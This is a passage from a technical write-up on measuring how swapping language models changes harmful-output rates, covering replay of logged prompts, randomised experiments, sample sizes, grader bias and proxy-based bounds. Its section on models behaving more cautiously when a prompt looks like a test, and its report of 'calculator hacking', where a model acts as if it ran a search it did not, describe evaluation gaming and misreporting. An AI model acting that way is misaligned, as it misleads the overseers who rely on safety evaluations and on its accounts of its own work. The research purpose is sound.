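$$E[Y(m)] = E_X\Big[E_{O \sim \text{replay}(X, m)}\big[r(X, O)\big]\Big]$$

The proof has four steps. Assumptions 1 and 4 together imply that, in the experiment, the user's state is independent of the model and the output given the context:

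$$U \perp (M, O) \mid X$$

An output therefore carries no information about who received it, so $r$ averages over the usual mix of users for that context. The same $r$ applies if the evaluator gives everyone model $m$ (assumption 3). Replay shows which outputs those users would see (assumption 2), so averaging $r$ over the replayed outputs gives the model's value in one context. Averaging these values over the experiment's contexts gives the model's value in the target population (assumption 5).

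The proof doesn't use the log. The log's scores can't replace those from the experiment, because the users who chose a model may be unusually strict or lenient. Jin and Syrgkanis use the log only afterwards, to reduce random error.

The experiment would identify these averages even without replay, since the theorem covers only models that the experiment included. Replay adds precision because the evaluator can learn one scoring rule from every model's outputs and apply it to as many replayed outputs as needed. But exact texts rarely recur, so the evaluator must estimate $r$ with a regression that generalises from a few scored outputs to many new ones.

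### What the log adds in practice

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways to estimate the scoring rule. Their main benchmark used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarising systems, with one stored summary for each pair. A language model rated the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of user weighted these qualities differently. Each method picked a system for every held-out article. A method's regret is the average score lost by not picking the best system.

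| How the method learns the scoring rule | Average rank | Regret, 20 randomised labels | Regret, 200 randomised labels | Error in a system's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pools log and experiment, with weights chosen on the experiment | 2.04 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.048 |
| Log only | 2.83 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.048 |
| Experiment only | 2.90 | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.084 |
| Log, then a correction from the experiment | 3.21 | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | – |
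| Log, then a pooled correction | 4.40 | – | – | – |
| Text features from the log, scores from the experiment | 5.62 | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.020 |

The ranks are averages over 48 settings. The regret columns are for a log of 2,000 records, and the last column is for 20,000 records and 100 to 800 randomised labels.

The log helped when there were 20 randomised labels, but with 200 the experiment alone did slightly better than any method that used the log. The differences are small, and some may be due to chance. Experiment-only regret with 20 labels changed to 0.0140 in the runs with a larger log, even though that method does not use the log.

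The last column matters more than regret to an evaluator comparing two models overall. The method that was worst at picking a system for each article had the smallest error in the systems' average scores.

The second benchmark used software patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems. The best method depended on how the patches were scored. Features learned from the log helped when the score mostly reflected a patch's size and focus, but did worse than the log-based methods when more than about a quarter of the score depended on whether the patch fixed the problem.

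In both benchmarks, Jin and Syrgkanis simulated the routing and the experiment by resampling stored outputs, and they measured quality rather than harm. The log-only method did well partly because it, too, scored every system's stored output on the same articles. The benchmarks therefore don't show how misleading a real log of harmful outputs would be.

### When replay alone is enough

The experiment's only job in the formula is to supply the scoring rule $r$. If a fixed grader receives just the prompt and the output, the evaluator already has that rule and can apply it by running the grader. The user's state no longer affects the outcome, so the evaluator needs no randomised labels. With $n$ prompts from the target population, the estimate is

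$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big[J(x_i, O_i(A)) - J(x_i, O_i(B))\big]$$

where $J$ is 1 if the grader marks the output as harmful. Replay must still reproduce real use, including every input that the model would have received.

Randomising the choice of model is necessary when users decide what counts as harm. In the earlier example, A's users reported 60% of harmful outputs and B's users 30%, which made A look worse. Under random assignment, each model would get half of each group of users, and users would report 45% of the harmful outputs from either model. The measured rates would be 3.0% for A and 4.7% for B. Both are too low, but A correctly has the lower rate. Randomisation is also necessary if the outcome happens outside the conversation, such as whether someone acted on dangerous advice.

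### Running a replay

A replay for harmful outputs has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts from the target population, with their system prompts, files and earlier turns.
2. Run every model on every prompt, with the filters and sampling settings that users would get.
3. Remove the models' names, shuffle the outputs and give them all to the same grader.
4. Subtract one model's result from the other's on each prompt, average the differences, and calculate a standard error that allows for groups of similar prompts.

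In step 2, the evaluator should also replay the prompts through the model that originally answered them. If model B produced harmful outputs on 4.8% of its own logged prompts but on 3% of them in the replay, the replay does not match real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, generated the next response with a newer model, and compared the resulting rates of misbehaviour with those after the model's release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among harmful-content categories whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's sets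 of deliberately difficult prompts.

For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates barely changed. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by half or more, replay was closer than that assumption in 8.

Replay's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and live systems. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A comparison of two models can still be correct despite some of these differences, because changing both rates by the same factor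 doesn't change which is higher.

Outside evaluators rarely have private logs, but they can replay public conversations. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat were correct about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but weak support for choosing between two particular models.

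### How many prompts a rare harm requires

Suppose A produces harmful outputs on 1 in 1,000 prompts and B on 2 in 1,000. Let $\Delta$ be the difference, 0.001, and let $d$ be the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two models produces a harmful output. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{d - \Delta^2}{\Delta^2}$$

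prompts. The answer depends on how often the models fail on the same ones:

| Prompts that draw harm from A | $d$ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Also draw it from B only by chance | 0.003 | 23,500 |
| Half also draw it from B | 0.002 | 15,700 |
| All also draw it from B | 0.001 | 7,800 |

A randomised experiment does not produce pairs, so it needs about 23,500 conversations for each model. In the first row, the evaluator would expect about 24 harmful outputs from A and 47 from B. A test with 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's official set, would detect the difference only about half the time. A test with 1,000 prompts would typically produce one or two harmful outputs from each model, or none.

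*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a rule for harms that may not appear in a sample at all. With 100,000 samples, a harm has a 95% chance of appearing at least once if its true rate is about 3 in 100,000. In general, finding no harm in $n$ prompts rules out only rates above about $3/n$.

Grader errors can matter more than the number of prompts. If a grader catches 95% of harmful outputs but also flags 1% of harmless ones, the two models' measured rates become 1.09% and 1.19%, and the evaluator needs about 200,000 prompts instead of 23,500. People can correct most of this problem by reading the flagged outputs, of which there would be about 540 across both models with 23,500 prompts. After they removed the false alarms, about 24,700 prompts would be enough.

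The evaluator can also replay risky-looking prompts more often than others, then weight the results to match the population. Suppose a classifier that takes little compute flags 5% of prompts, and nearly all the harm occurs on those. The models' rates on them would be 2% and 4%, and about 1,140 such prompts would be enough to detect the difference. The evaluator still has to sample the unflagged prompts, because one harmful output in a sample of 1,000 would add almost 0.1 percentage points to a model's estimated overall rate, about as much as the difference between the two models.

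Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, reduce noise differently, by giving both models the same random numbers for choosing each token. This doesn't change the expected difference between the models, and on a multiple-choice knowledge test it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 40%. The method requires control over how the models generate text. The tests used closely related Llama models, and the saving would probably be smaller for two models that write long, different answers.

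### Models that respond differently to a test

Replay assumes that a model behaves as it would in real use. If a model treats a prompt differently because it looks like a test, the measured rate may be wrong, and the error may differ between models. In the running example, suppose B became more cautious in tests and its harmful-output rate on risky prompts fell from 30% to 15%. Its measured overall rate would be 5.9%, below A's 6.7%, and the evaluator would choose the wrong model.

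Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested this in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* by giving models the same 20 tasks with different introductions, which described the task as part of a safety evaluation, a message from a live user, or a standalone request. OLMo-3-Instruct complied harmfully 3.6% of the time in the evaluation version and 7.1% in the live-user version. Three other small models showed the opposite pattern, refusing 9 to 20 percentage points more often when the prompt mentioned a live user. With a second grader, most of the differences between model families disappeared. Twenty tasks are too few to settle the size of these effects, but the study shows that models don't always behave more safely when a prompt mentions a test.

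Other evidence from 2026 is also mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This comparison may be confounded, because the most blatant hazards may both look like tests and be easy to refuse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour.

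Real prompts reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones on this measure and on two others based on the model's reasoning.

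An evaluator can make the same comparison by counting how often each model mentions being tested, both in the replay and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer doing this and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A low count is therefore only weak evidence that a model didn't recognise the test. If the counts differ greatly between the two models, the evaluator has a reason to distrust the comparison.

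### Withdrawn models, conversations and tools

If B is no longer available, the evaluator can still run A on the prompts that B answered and grade the new outputs alongside B's stored ones. This gives 2.9% for A and 4.8% for B, an effect of −1.9 points on B's prompts, which is the relevant effect for a company that has moved B's users to A. The log doesn't show how B would have answered A's prompts, so the effect on the whole population remains unknown.

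In longer conversations, replay usually regenerates only one response. The earlier replies still come from the old model, so the test doesn't measure differences in how the two models steer a conversation over many turns. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they graded only the final response, so the result might not hold for harm that builds up gradually.

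Randomisation handles multi-turn conversations better than replaying prompts does. The company randomly assigns a model at the start of each conversation, and the evaluator records whether any response was harmful. Later prompts can depend on earlier replies without causing bias, because those replies are part of the model's effect. If a safety filter moves some conversations to another model, the evaluator should still count them under the model originally assigned. Dropping them would remove the riskiest conversations from whichever model has the stricter filter.

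Replay is also difficult when a model uses tools, because files and websites may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. When a GPT-5.4 judge compared a real continuation with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access, which few outside evaluators could assemble. With WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll found prediction errors about 37 times larger in categories related to tool use than in the others.

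### Graders whose errors depend on the model

Replay gives both models the same prompts, but it can't correct for a grader that treats their outputs differently. Hiding the models' names helps only partly, because a grader can still react to a model's style. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model grade responses from 15 models by four developers, and they acknowledge that it may favour OpenAI's models. Switching to a different grader barely changed the ranking, but that grader was also from OpenAI, so the check is weak evidence against favouritism. Their ranking also agreed on 53 of 55 pairs with one from Petri, a testing tool developed by Anthropic, which is more reassuring.

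Frauen and colleagues describe the general problem as one of identification. If a grader favours long responses and no unbiased human labels exist, the true effect is not identified, and grading more responses only makes the biased estimate more precise.

CARE, the method by Zhao and colleagues for separating quality from biases that several graders share, tries to correct such biases without human labels. It starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the graders' scores, $\Theta$, and splits it into two parts:

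$$\Theta = S - L$$

The matrix $S$ has few non-zero entries and describes direct links between particular graders. $L$ has low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors account for all of it. The simpler version of CARE treats the strongest of these factors as quality and uses it to set each grader's weight. A second version, for hidden variables with two values, uses $S$ to sort the graders into three groups that are independent given the factors. It then recovers the factors from how the three groups' scores vary together.

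Unlike the deconfounder, CARE uses its hidden factor to infer the outcome, from several flawed measurements of it.

Results on the two datasets closest to harmful outputs were mixed:

| Correct labels | Toxic comments | Safer of two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| Average score | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| Best earlier method | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| CARE, simpler version | 77.8% | 69.0% |
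| CARE, three-group version | 74.9% | 73.1% |

CARE can mislead a comparison between models. If every grader likes A's polite tone, tone will move all their scores together and may become the strongest factor, which CARE would then treat as quality. Any human ratings used to check the factor should therefore cover outputs from both models.

Human labels can also correct the estimate directly. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, have people label a random subset of outputs while a cheap grader scores all of them. For a single model, the basic form of their estimate is

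$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{subset}} - \beta\,(\bar S_{\text{subset}} - \bar S_{\text{all}})$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average human label, $\bar S$ is the average grader score, and $\beta$ reflects how closely the two are related. The grader's bias appears in both averages of $S$ and cancels out.

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, a system was harmful half the time but measured at 60%. If people find harm in 53% of the subset, and the grader flags 63% of the subset and 60% of all outputs, then $\beta$ is 0.625 given that grader's accuracy, and the estimate is 53 − 0.625 × (63 − 60) = 51.1%. If people label a tenth of the outputs, adding the grader makes the estimate about as precise as 1.5 times as many human labels would.

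The gain nearly disappears when harm is rare. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the gain falls to about 1.08 times. A random subset of 1,000 outputs would also contain only one or two harmful ones, too few to show whether the grader's errors differ between models. The evaluator should instead have people read every output that the grader flags and a random sample of each model's outputs that it passes.

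## Using proxies and bounds when prompts cannot be replayed

Evaluators can replay prompts only if the prompts were stored and at least one model still runs. If a company has kept only prompt features, risk remains a hidden confounder. An evaluator can still estimate the model's effect if the log contains two proxies for risk that meet stricter conditions than ordinary features do. Otherwise, the evaluator can only estimate a range for the effect.

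### Adjusting for a single proxy

Suppose the company ran every prompt through one small, fixed model before deleting the text, and stored whether a grader marked the reply as harmful. This reference model gives harmful replies to 60% of risky prompts and 10% of ordinary ones, so the stored label, called the reference score, is a noisy measure of whether the prompt is risky.

In the two-model log, adjusting for the reference score as if it were risk itself would lower the estimate from +5.7 points to +3.7, but the true effect is −3.7. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (Kottler and Cochran, 2026) attributes this kind of error to imbalance that remains among units with the same proxy value. Among prompts that drew a harmful reply from the reference model, 86% of A's are risky, compared with 40% of B's.

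The evaluator could correct for this if they knew the 60% and 10% rates. The reference model gave harmful replies to 57.6% of the 1,050 prompts that drew harm from A. If A and the reference model fail independently on prompts of equal risk, about 1,000 of those prompts must have been risky, which fills the free cell in A's table. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) credits Greenland and Lash with a correction of this kind, but notes that analysts usually don't know a proxy's error rates. It also cites work by Kuroki and Pearl showing that those rates can sometimes be worked out from several proxies.

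### Two proxies with separate roles

Proximal causal inference uses one proxy on the side of the outcome and another on the side of the cause. In the usage log, let $W$ be the reference score, $Z$ the channel through which a prompt arrived (the website or a phone app), and $U$ the hidden risk. Ai and Shan (2025), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Unmeasured Confounding and Proxies*, give the general conditions, which here become

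$$W \perp (M, Z) \mid U, \qquad Z \perp Y \mid M, U$$

Among prompts of equal risk, the reference score must be unrelated to both the choice of model and the channel. The channel may be related to the choice of model, but it must not directly affect harm. So if A's harmful-output rate differs between the website and the app, the prompts sent through them must differ in risk, and the reference score shows by how much.

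The deconfounder doesn't assign the features separate roles, so when harm varies with a feature, we can't tell from the data whether the feature itself or the hidden risk is the cause.

### The calculation for model A

| | Risky prompts (hidden) | Harmful replies from the reference model | Harmful outputs from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's prompts from the website | 40% | 30% | 8.6% |
| A's prompts from the app | 60% | 40% | 12.4% |
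| All 20,000 prompts | 30% | 25% | to be estimated |

Between the website and the app, the reference model's rate rises by 10 points and A's by 3.8, so A's rate rises by 0.38 points for each point on the reference model. The reference rate for the whole log is 5 points below the website's. A's rate on the common mix is therefore

$$8.6 - 0.38 \times 5 = 6.7\%$$

which is correct. The straight line is justified because there are only two kinds of prompt. Each model's rate is an average of two fixed values, weighted by the same share of risky prompts, so the two rates change in proportion. The evaluator never needs the hidden column or the reference model's rates of 60% and 10%.

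The same method works for B. Suppose the channel splits B's log into two equal groups, with 5% and 15% risky prompts. B's rates are then 3.4% and 6.2%, and the reference rates are 12.5% and 17.5%. Extending the line through these two points to a reference rate of 25% gives 10.4% for B, so the estimated effect is −3.7 points, which matches the true effect.

In general, the evaluator looks for a bridge function $h$ that converts the reference score into harm:

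$$E[Y \mid M, Z] = E[h(W, M) \mid M, Z], \qquad E[Y(a)] = E[h(W, a)]$$

For model A, $h$ is 35.2% when the reference reply was harmful and −2.8% when it wasn't. Averaging these values over the whole log gives 0.25 × 35.2% − 0.75 × 2.8% = 6.7%, though neither value is a harmful-output rate on its own.

The proxies must also vary enough to track the confounder, a condition called completeness. If the confounder and the channel are both categorical, the channel needs at least as many categories as the confounder. Two channels, such as a website and an app, are enough if prompts are either ordinary or risky, but not if some risky prompts are far more dangerous than others. The reference score would then also need more values, such as the number of harmful replies in ten tries.

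### How the reference score and the channel could fail

The reference score fails as an outcome-side proxy if a router chose the model using that score or a similar classifier. It also fails if it misses a confounder, such as knowledge of a jailbreak that works on model A but not on the reference model. People who know the jailbreak would prefer A, and using it would raise A's rate of harmful outputs without changing the score.

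The channel fails if it changes what the model does. A phone app may have its own system prompt or an extra filter, or may ask for shorter replies. If something in the app added one percentage point to A's rate, A's true rate on the common mix would be 6.7% on the website and 7.7% in the app, but the calculation would give 6.2%. The estimate falls when the true rate rises because the method counts the extra harm as risk and corrects for it.

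Ai and Shan emphasise that an evaluator cannot test these conditions with the data, but they suggest using time order to choose proxies. The outcome-side proxy could be one of the negative controls suggested earlier, whether the same user received a harmful output before either model was released. The treatment-side proxy must not cause the outcome, and a variable from after the outcome can't have done so. The user's next choice of model meets that requirement but is still a poor proxy, since a harmful reply may be the reason the user switched.

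A default model that the company assigned to each account at random would be more credible than the channel. Such a variable is an instrument. *Demystifying Proximal Causal Inference* (2025) distinguishes instruments from proxies because an instrument must be independent of the hidden confounder. The random default can still replace the channel within A's log, because prompts there from accounts whose default was B come from people who deliberately switched to A, and they may send riskier prompts. The default has no effect of its own on harm, provided it changes only which model users see first.

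### Weak proxies

The calculation divides by the difference in reference rates between the two groups. If the channel is only weakly related to risk, that difference is small and any error grows. The table keeps A's 10,000 prompts in two equal groups and varies how much the groups differ:

| Risky share in A's two groups | Reference rates | Standard error of A's estimated rate | Estimate if the app adds one point of harm |
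|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 30% and 40% | 0.7 points | 6.2% |
| 45% and 55% | 32.5% and 37.5% | 1.3 points | 5.2% |
| 49% and 51% | 34.5% and 35.5% | 6.6 points | −2.8% |

If the risk were recorded, the standard error would be about 0.2 points. In the last row, even 6.6 points is too low, because the difference in reference rates is one point, with a standard error of about one point. A larger log would reduce the random error but not the error in the last column.

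D'Amour added two proxies to the simulation in which a weak penalty had determined the estimate. The penalty then had almost no effect, but the estimates still varied considerably between runs. With continuous proxies, the equation for the bridge function is ill-posed, meaning that small errors in the observed averages can produce large errors in the solution. Analysts usually assume a simple form for the function to keep the solution stable.

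### Replacing the reference score with a factor model

If the log has no reference score, a factor model of the prompt features might supply the same information. *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves that many causes together with an auxiliary variable can identify the effects. The auxiliary variable must have no effect on the outcome once the causes and the confounder are fixed.

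In the example, the factor model would tell the evaluator that 40% of A's website prompts and 60% of its app prompts are risky. If $r$ and $o$ are A's rates on risky and ordinary prompts, then

$$0.4\,r + 0.6\,o = 8.6\%, \qquad 0.6\,r + 0.4\,o = 12.4\%$$

The only solution is $r = 20\%$ and $o = 1\%$, which again gives 6.7% on the common mix. D'Amour's theorem doesn't apply because the channel provides a second equation. The method also avoids the conflict between pinpointing and overlap because it uses only the distribution of risk, not estimates for individual prompts.

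The auxiliary-variable method still depends on the factor model. In the linear version, each hidden factor must affect at least three causes, there must be at least as many auxiliary variables as factors, and the analyst must choose the right number of factors. When Miao and colleagues simulated auxiliary variables with small direct effects on the outcome, every method they compared gave biased estimates for the confounded causes, and none was consistently better than ordinary regression.

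#### Features with no effect on harm

Miao and colleagues also prove a result that needs no auxiliary variable. It requires that more than half of the confounded causes have no effect on the outcome, but the analyst doesn't have to know which ones. With one hidden factor and 11 confounded causes, at most five may have an effect.

In the earlier linear example with ten features, the language model's true effect is −0.1, but naive regression gives +0.12. If a feature has no effect on harm, its coefficient of 0.11 in that regression is entirely bias. The factor model shows that risk is tied twice as strongly to the choice of language model as to each feature, so the bias in the language model's coefficient must be 0.22. Subtracting it gives the correct −0.1. A robust regression finds the value that fits most features and treats the others as outliers.

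If every feature has its own effect of 0.1, as in the original example, the features' coefficients are all 0.21. The method wrongly treats all of that as bias and estimates the model's effect as −0.3, the same wrong answer that the subset deconfounder gave. This kind of assumption is more plausible for genetic variants than for prompt features.

#### Wang and Blei's proxy argument

Wang and Blei came to see the deconfounder itself as a proxy method, first in *Multiple Causes* and then in *A Proxy Variable View of Shared Confounding* (Wang and Blei, 2021). To estimate the effect of some causes, they use others as outcome-side proxies. They need only some function of the remaining causes, rather than a variable, to have no effect on the outcome. For example, if heart attack risk depends on the ratio of two kinds of cholesterol, their product might have no effect and could fill that role.

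According to *Multiple Causes*, the analyst doesn't have to know this function, only that one exists. That assumption seems too weak. In D'Amour's linear counterexample with four or more unequal causes, almost every set of effects in the ignorance region has some combination of causes that leaves the outcome unchanged, so assuming that such a function exists rules out almost nothing. The argument is more convincing if at least two causes have no effect, because both would imply the same amount of confounding, while the amounts implied by other causes would match only by coincidence.

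Kottler and Cochran make the stricter assumption that none of the proxies directly affects the outcome, which allows a simpler method. They fit a factor model to the treatment and the proxies, then include the expected value of the hidden factor in a regression. This is close to the subset deconfounder, whose bias in the linear model disappears if the features it leaves out have no effect on harm.

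### When some proxies are invalid

Several recent methods are designed for analysts with many candidate proxies, some of which may be invalid. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) describes one by Rakshit and colleagues (2025) that takes the median estimate across candidates, which works if more than half are valid.

Jung's method holds out one block of proxies and searches for a summary of the rest. Once the summary is known, the held-out block should no longer help predict the treatment. If the analyst finds such a summary, they adjust for it. For the method to work, the held-out block must not itself influence the treatment, and it must reflect every difference in hidden risk that matters for the outcome.

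For the two-model log, an evaluator could hold out the moderator's label on the opening prompt and test whether the adjustment balances it. Adjusting for five features left a 16-point gap in that label between A's prompts and B's, so a summary of those features would fail the test and the evaluator would not report an estimate. With 20 features, the gap was 3 points. Jung proves that the remaining bias is at most proportional to the remaining imbalance, but the bound includes an unobservable constant, so a small imbalance is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a small bias.

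If the analyst doesn't know which block to hold out, Jung tries many splits and takes the most common estimate among those that pass. This works if the correct estimate occurs more often than any single wrong one. Features that one annotator derived from the same text could share an error that makes a wrong estimate more common than the correct one.

### Narrowing the range with knowledge about harm

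Without suitable proxies, the evaluator can report every effect that fits the log. Knowing only the risky share of each model's prompts left a range from −8.1 to +11.0 points. If risky prompts never lower the chance of harm, at least 525 of A's 1,050 harmful outputs and 48 of B's 480 came from risky prompts, and the ranges narrow:

| Assumption | Model A | Model B | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
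| Risk never lowers the chance of harm | 6.3–10.5% | 4.8–14.4% | −8.1 to +5.7 |
| Each model also fails on at most 2% of ordinary prompts | 6.3–7.1% | 10.4–14.4% | −8.1 to −3.3 |
| Truth | 6.7% | 10.4% | −3.7 |

The ranges in the first row still overlap, so we can't tell from the log which model is more harmful. The raw difference of +5.7 is now the largest possible effect, because A received more than its share of risky prompts and B received less.

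An upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs from ordinary prompts is much more informative. If neither model's rate on ordinary prompts exceeds $c$, then A's rate on the common mix is at most $6.3 + 0.4c$ and B's is at least $14.4 - 2c$, all in percentage points. A is therefore less harmful than B on that mix if $c$ is below about 3.4. Old test results on everyday prompts might support such a bound, even if neither model is still available.

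If the prompts are still available and only B is not, replaying them on A gives its 6.7% directly. Under the first assumption, the effect is between −7.7 and +1.9 points.

### Sensitivity analysis with many causes

*Copula-based Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Zheng, D'Amour and Franks, 2021) extends this approach to models with many causes and continuous variables. A copula describes how two variables depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed. The factor model gives the distribution of the confounder and the data give the distribution of the outcome, so only the copula linking the two is unknown, and it corresponds to the free cell in the two-by-two table.

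Zheng and colleagues usually assume a Gaussian copula, which suits cases where the outcome tends to move in one direction as the confounder rises. With one hidden factor and a Gaussian outcome, the bias of naive regression is then at most

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma_Y \sqrt{R^2}\;\frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sigma_U}$$

Here $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ is the difference in the hidden factor's average between the two settings of the causes. The terms $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_U$ are the standard deviations of the outcome and the factor given the causes. $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's remaining variation, after accounting for the causes, that the factor explains. The evaluator can estimate everything except $R^2$, which must lie between 0 and 1.

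In the earlier linear example with three causes, naive regression gave 0.7 for each effect. The formula gives a range of $0.7 \pm \sqrt{R^2}$, so with no limit on $R^2$ the effect lies between −0.3 and 1.7, as before. The sign could change only if the factor explained at least 49% of the remaining variation, a threshold called the robustness value. The factor actually explained 25%, which gives a range of 0.2 to 1.2, and the true effect was 0.2.

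The formula also shows that, unless the two settings have the same average risk, the range widens as the causes determine the factor more exactly, because $\sigma_U$ shrinks. In this Gaussian case, the naive estimate is always at the centre of the range, so no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error. For yes-or-no outcomes, Zheng and colleagues compute the limits numerically, and the naive estimate need not be at the centre. B's raw rate of 4.8%, for example, is at the bottom of its narrowed range.

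#### Judging how strong the confounding could be

A similar calculation works for the two-model log without a copula. If risk explains the same share of the variation in harm within each model's log, the raw difference of +5.7 points falls to zero when that share is 4.6%. The true shares are about 10% for A and 15% for B.

To judge whether a threshold like 4.6% is plausible, Zheng and colleagues compare it with how much the recorded causes explain. That comparison could mislead here because the recorded features are noisy measurements of risk, so risk itself explains far more than any of them. A feature that appears in 60% of risky prompts and 20% of ordinary ones explains only 1.6% of the variation in A's harmful outputs and 1.2% in B's. From these figures, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that no hidden confounder is likely to be three times as strong as a recorded feature.

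The results also depend on the number of hidden factors. Both Zheng and colleagues and Miao and colleagues analysed data on 17 genes and the body weight of 227 mice. With two factors, Zheng and colleagues found that confounding would have to explain 80% of the remaining variation to reverse the estimated effect of one gene, *Gstm2*, but less than 2% to reverse the estimates for two others. When Miao and colleagues allowed three factors, they found no statistically significant effects, even for *Gstm2*.

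### Reporting a range

The range from −8.1 to +5.7 points differs from a confidence interval because, as Wang points out, more data generally won't shrink it to a single value. The evaluator should still extend each end to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 prompts per model, and treating the risky shares as known, adding a 95% margin at each end widens the range to about −9.4 to +6.4 points.

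An evaluator should report the population, the source of the risky shares, the number of hidden factors in the latent-factor model, the assumptions about harm, and the point at which the conclusion changes. For the two-model log, an evaluator could write: "Over these 20,000 prompts, replacing B with A would change the harmful-output rate by between −9.4 and +6.4 percentage points if risky prompts are at least as likely as ordinary ones to produce harmful outputs. Apart from sampling error, A is less harmful if neither model produces harmful outputs on more than 3.4% of ordinary prompts." A reader who knows how the models behave on ordinary prompts can judge whether the 3.4% condition holds.
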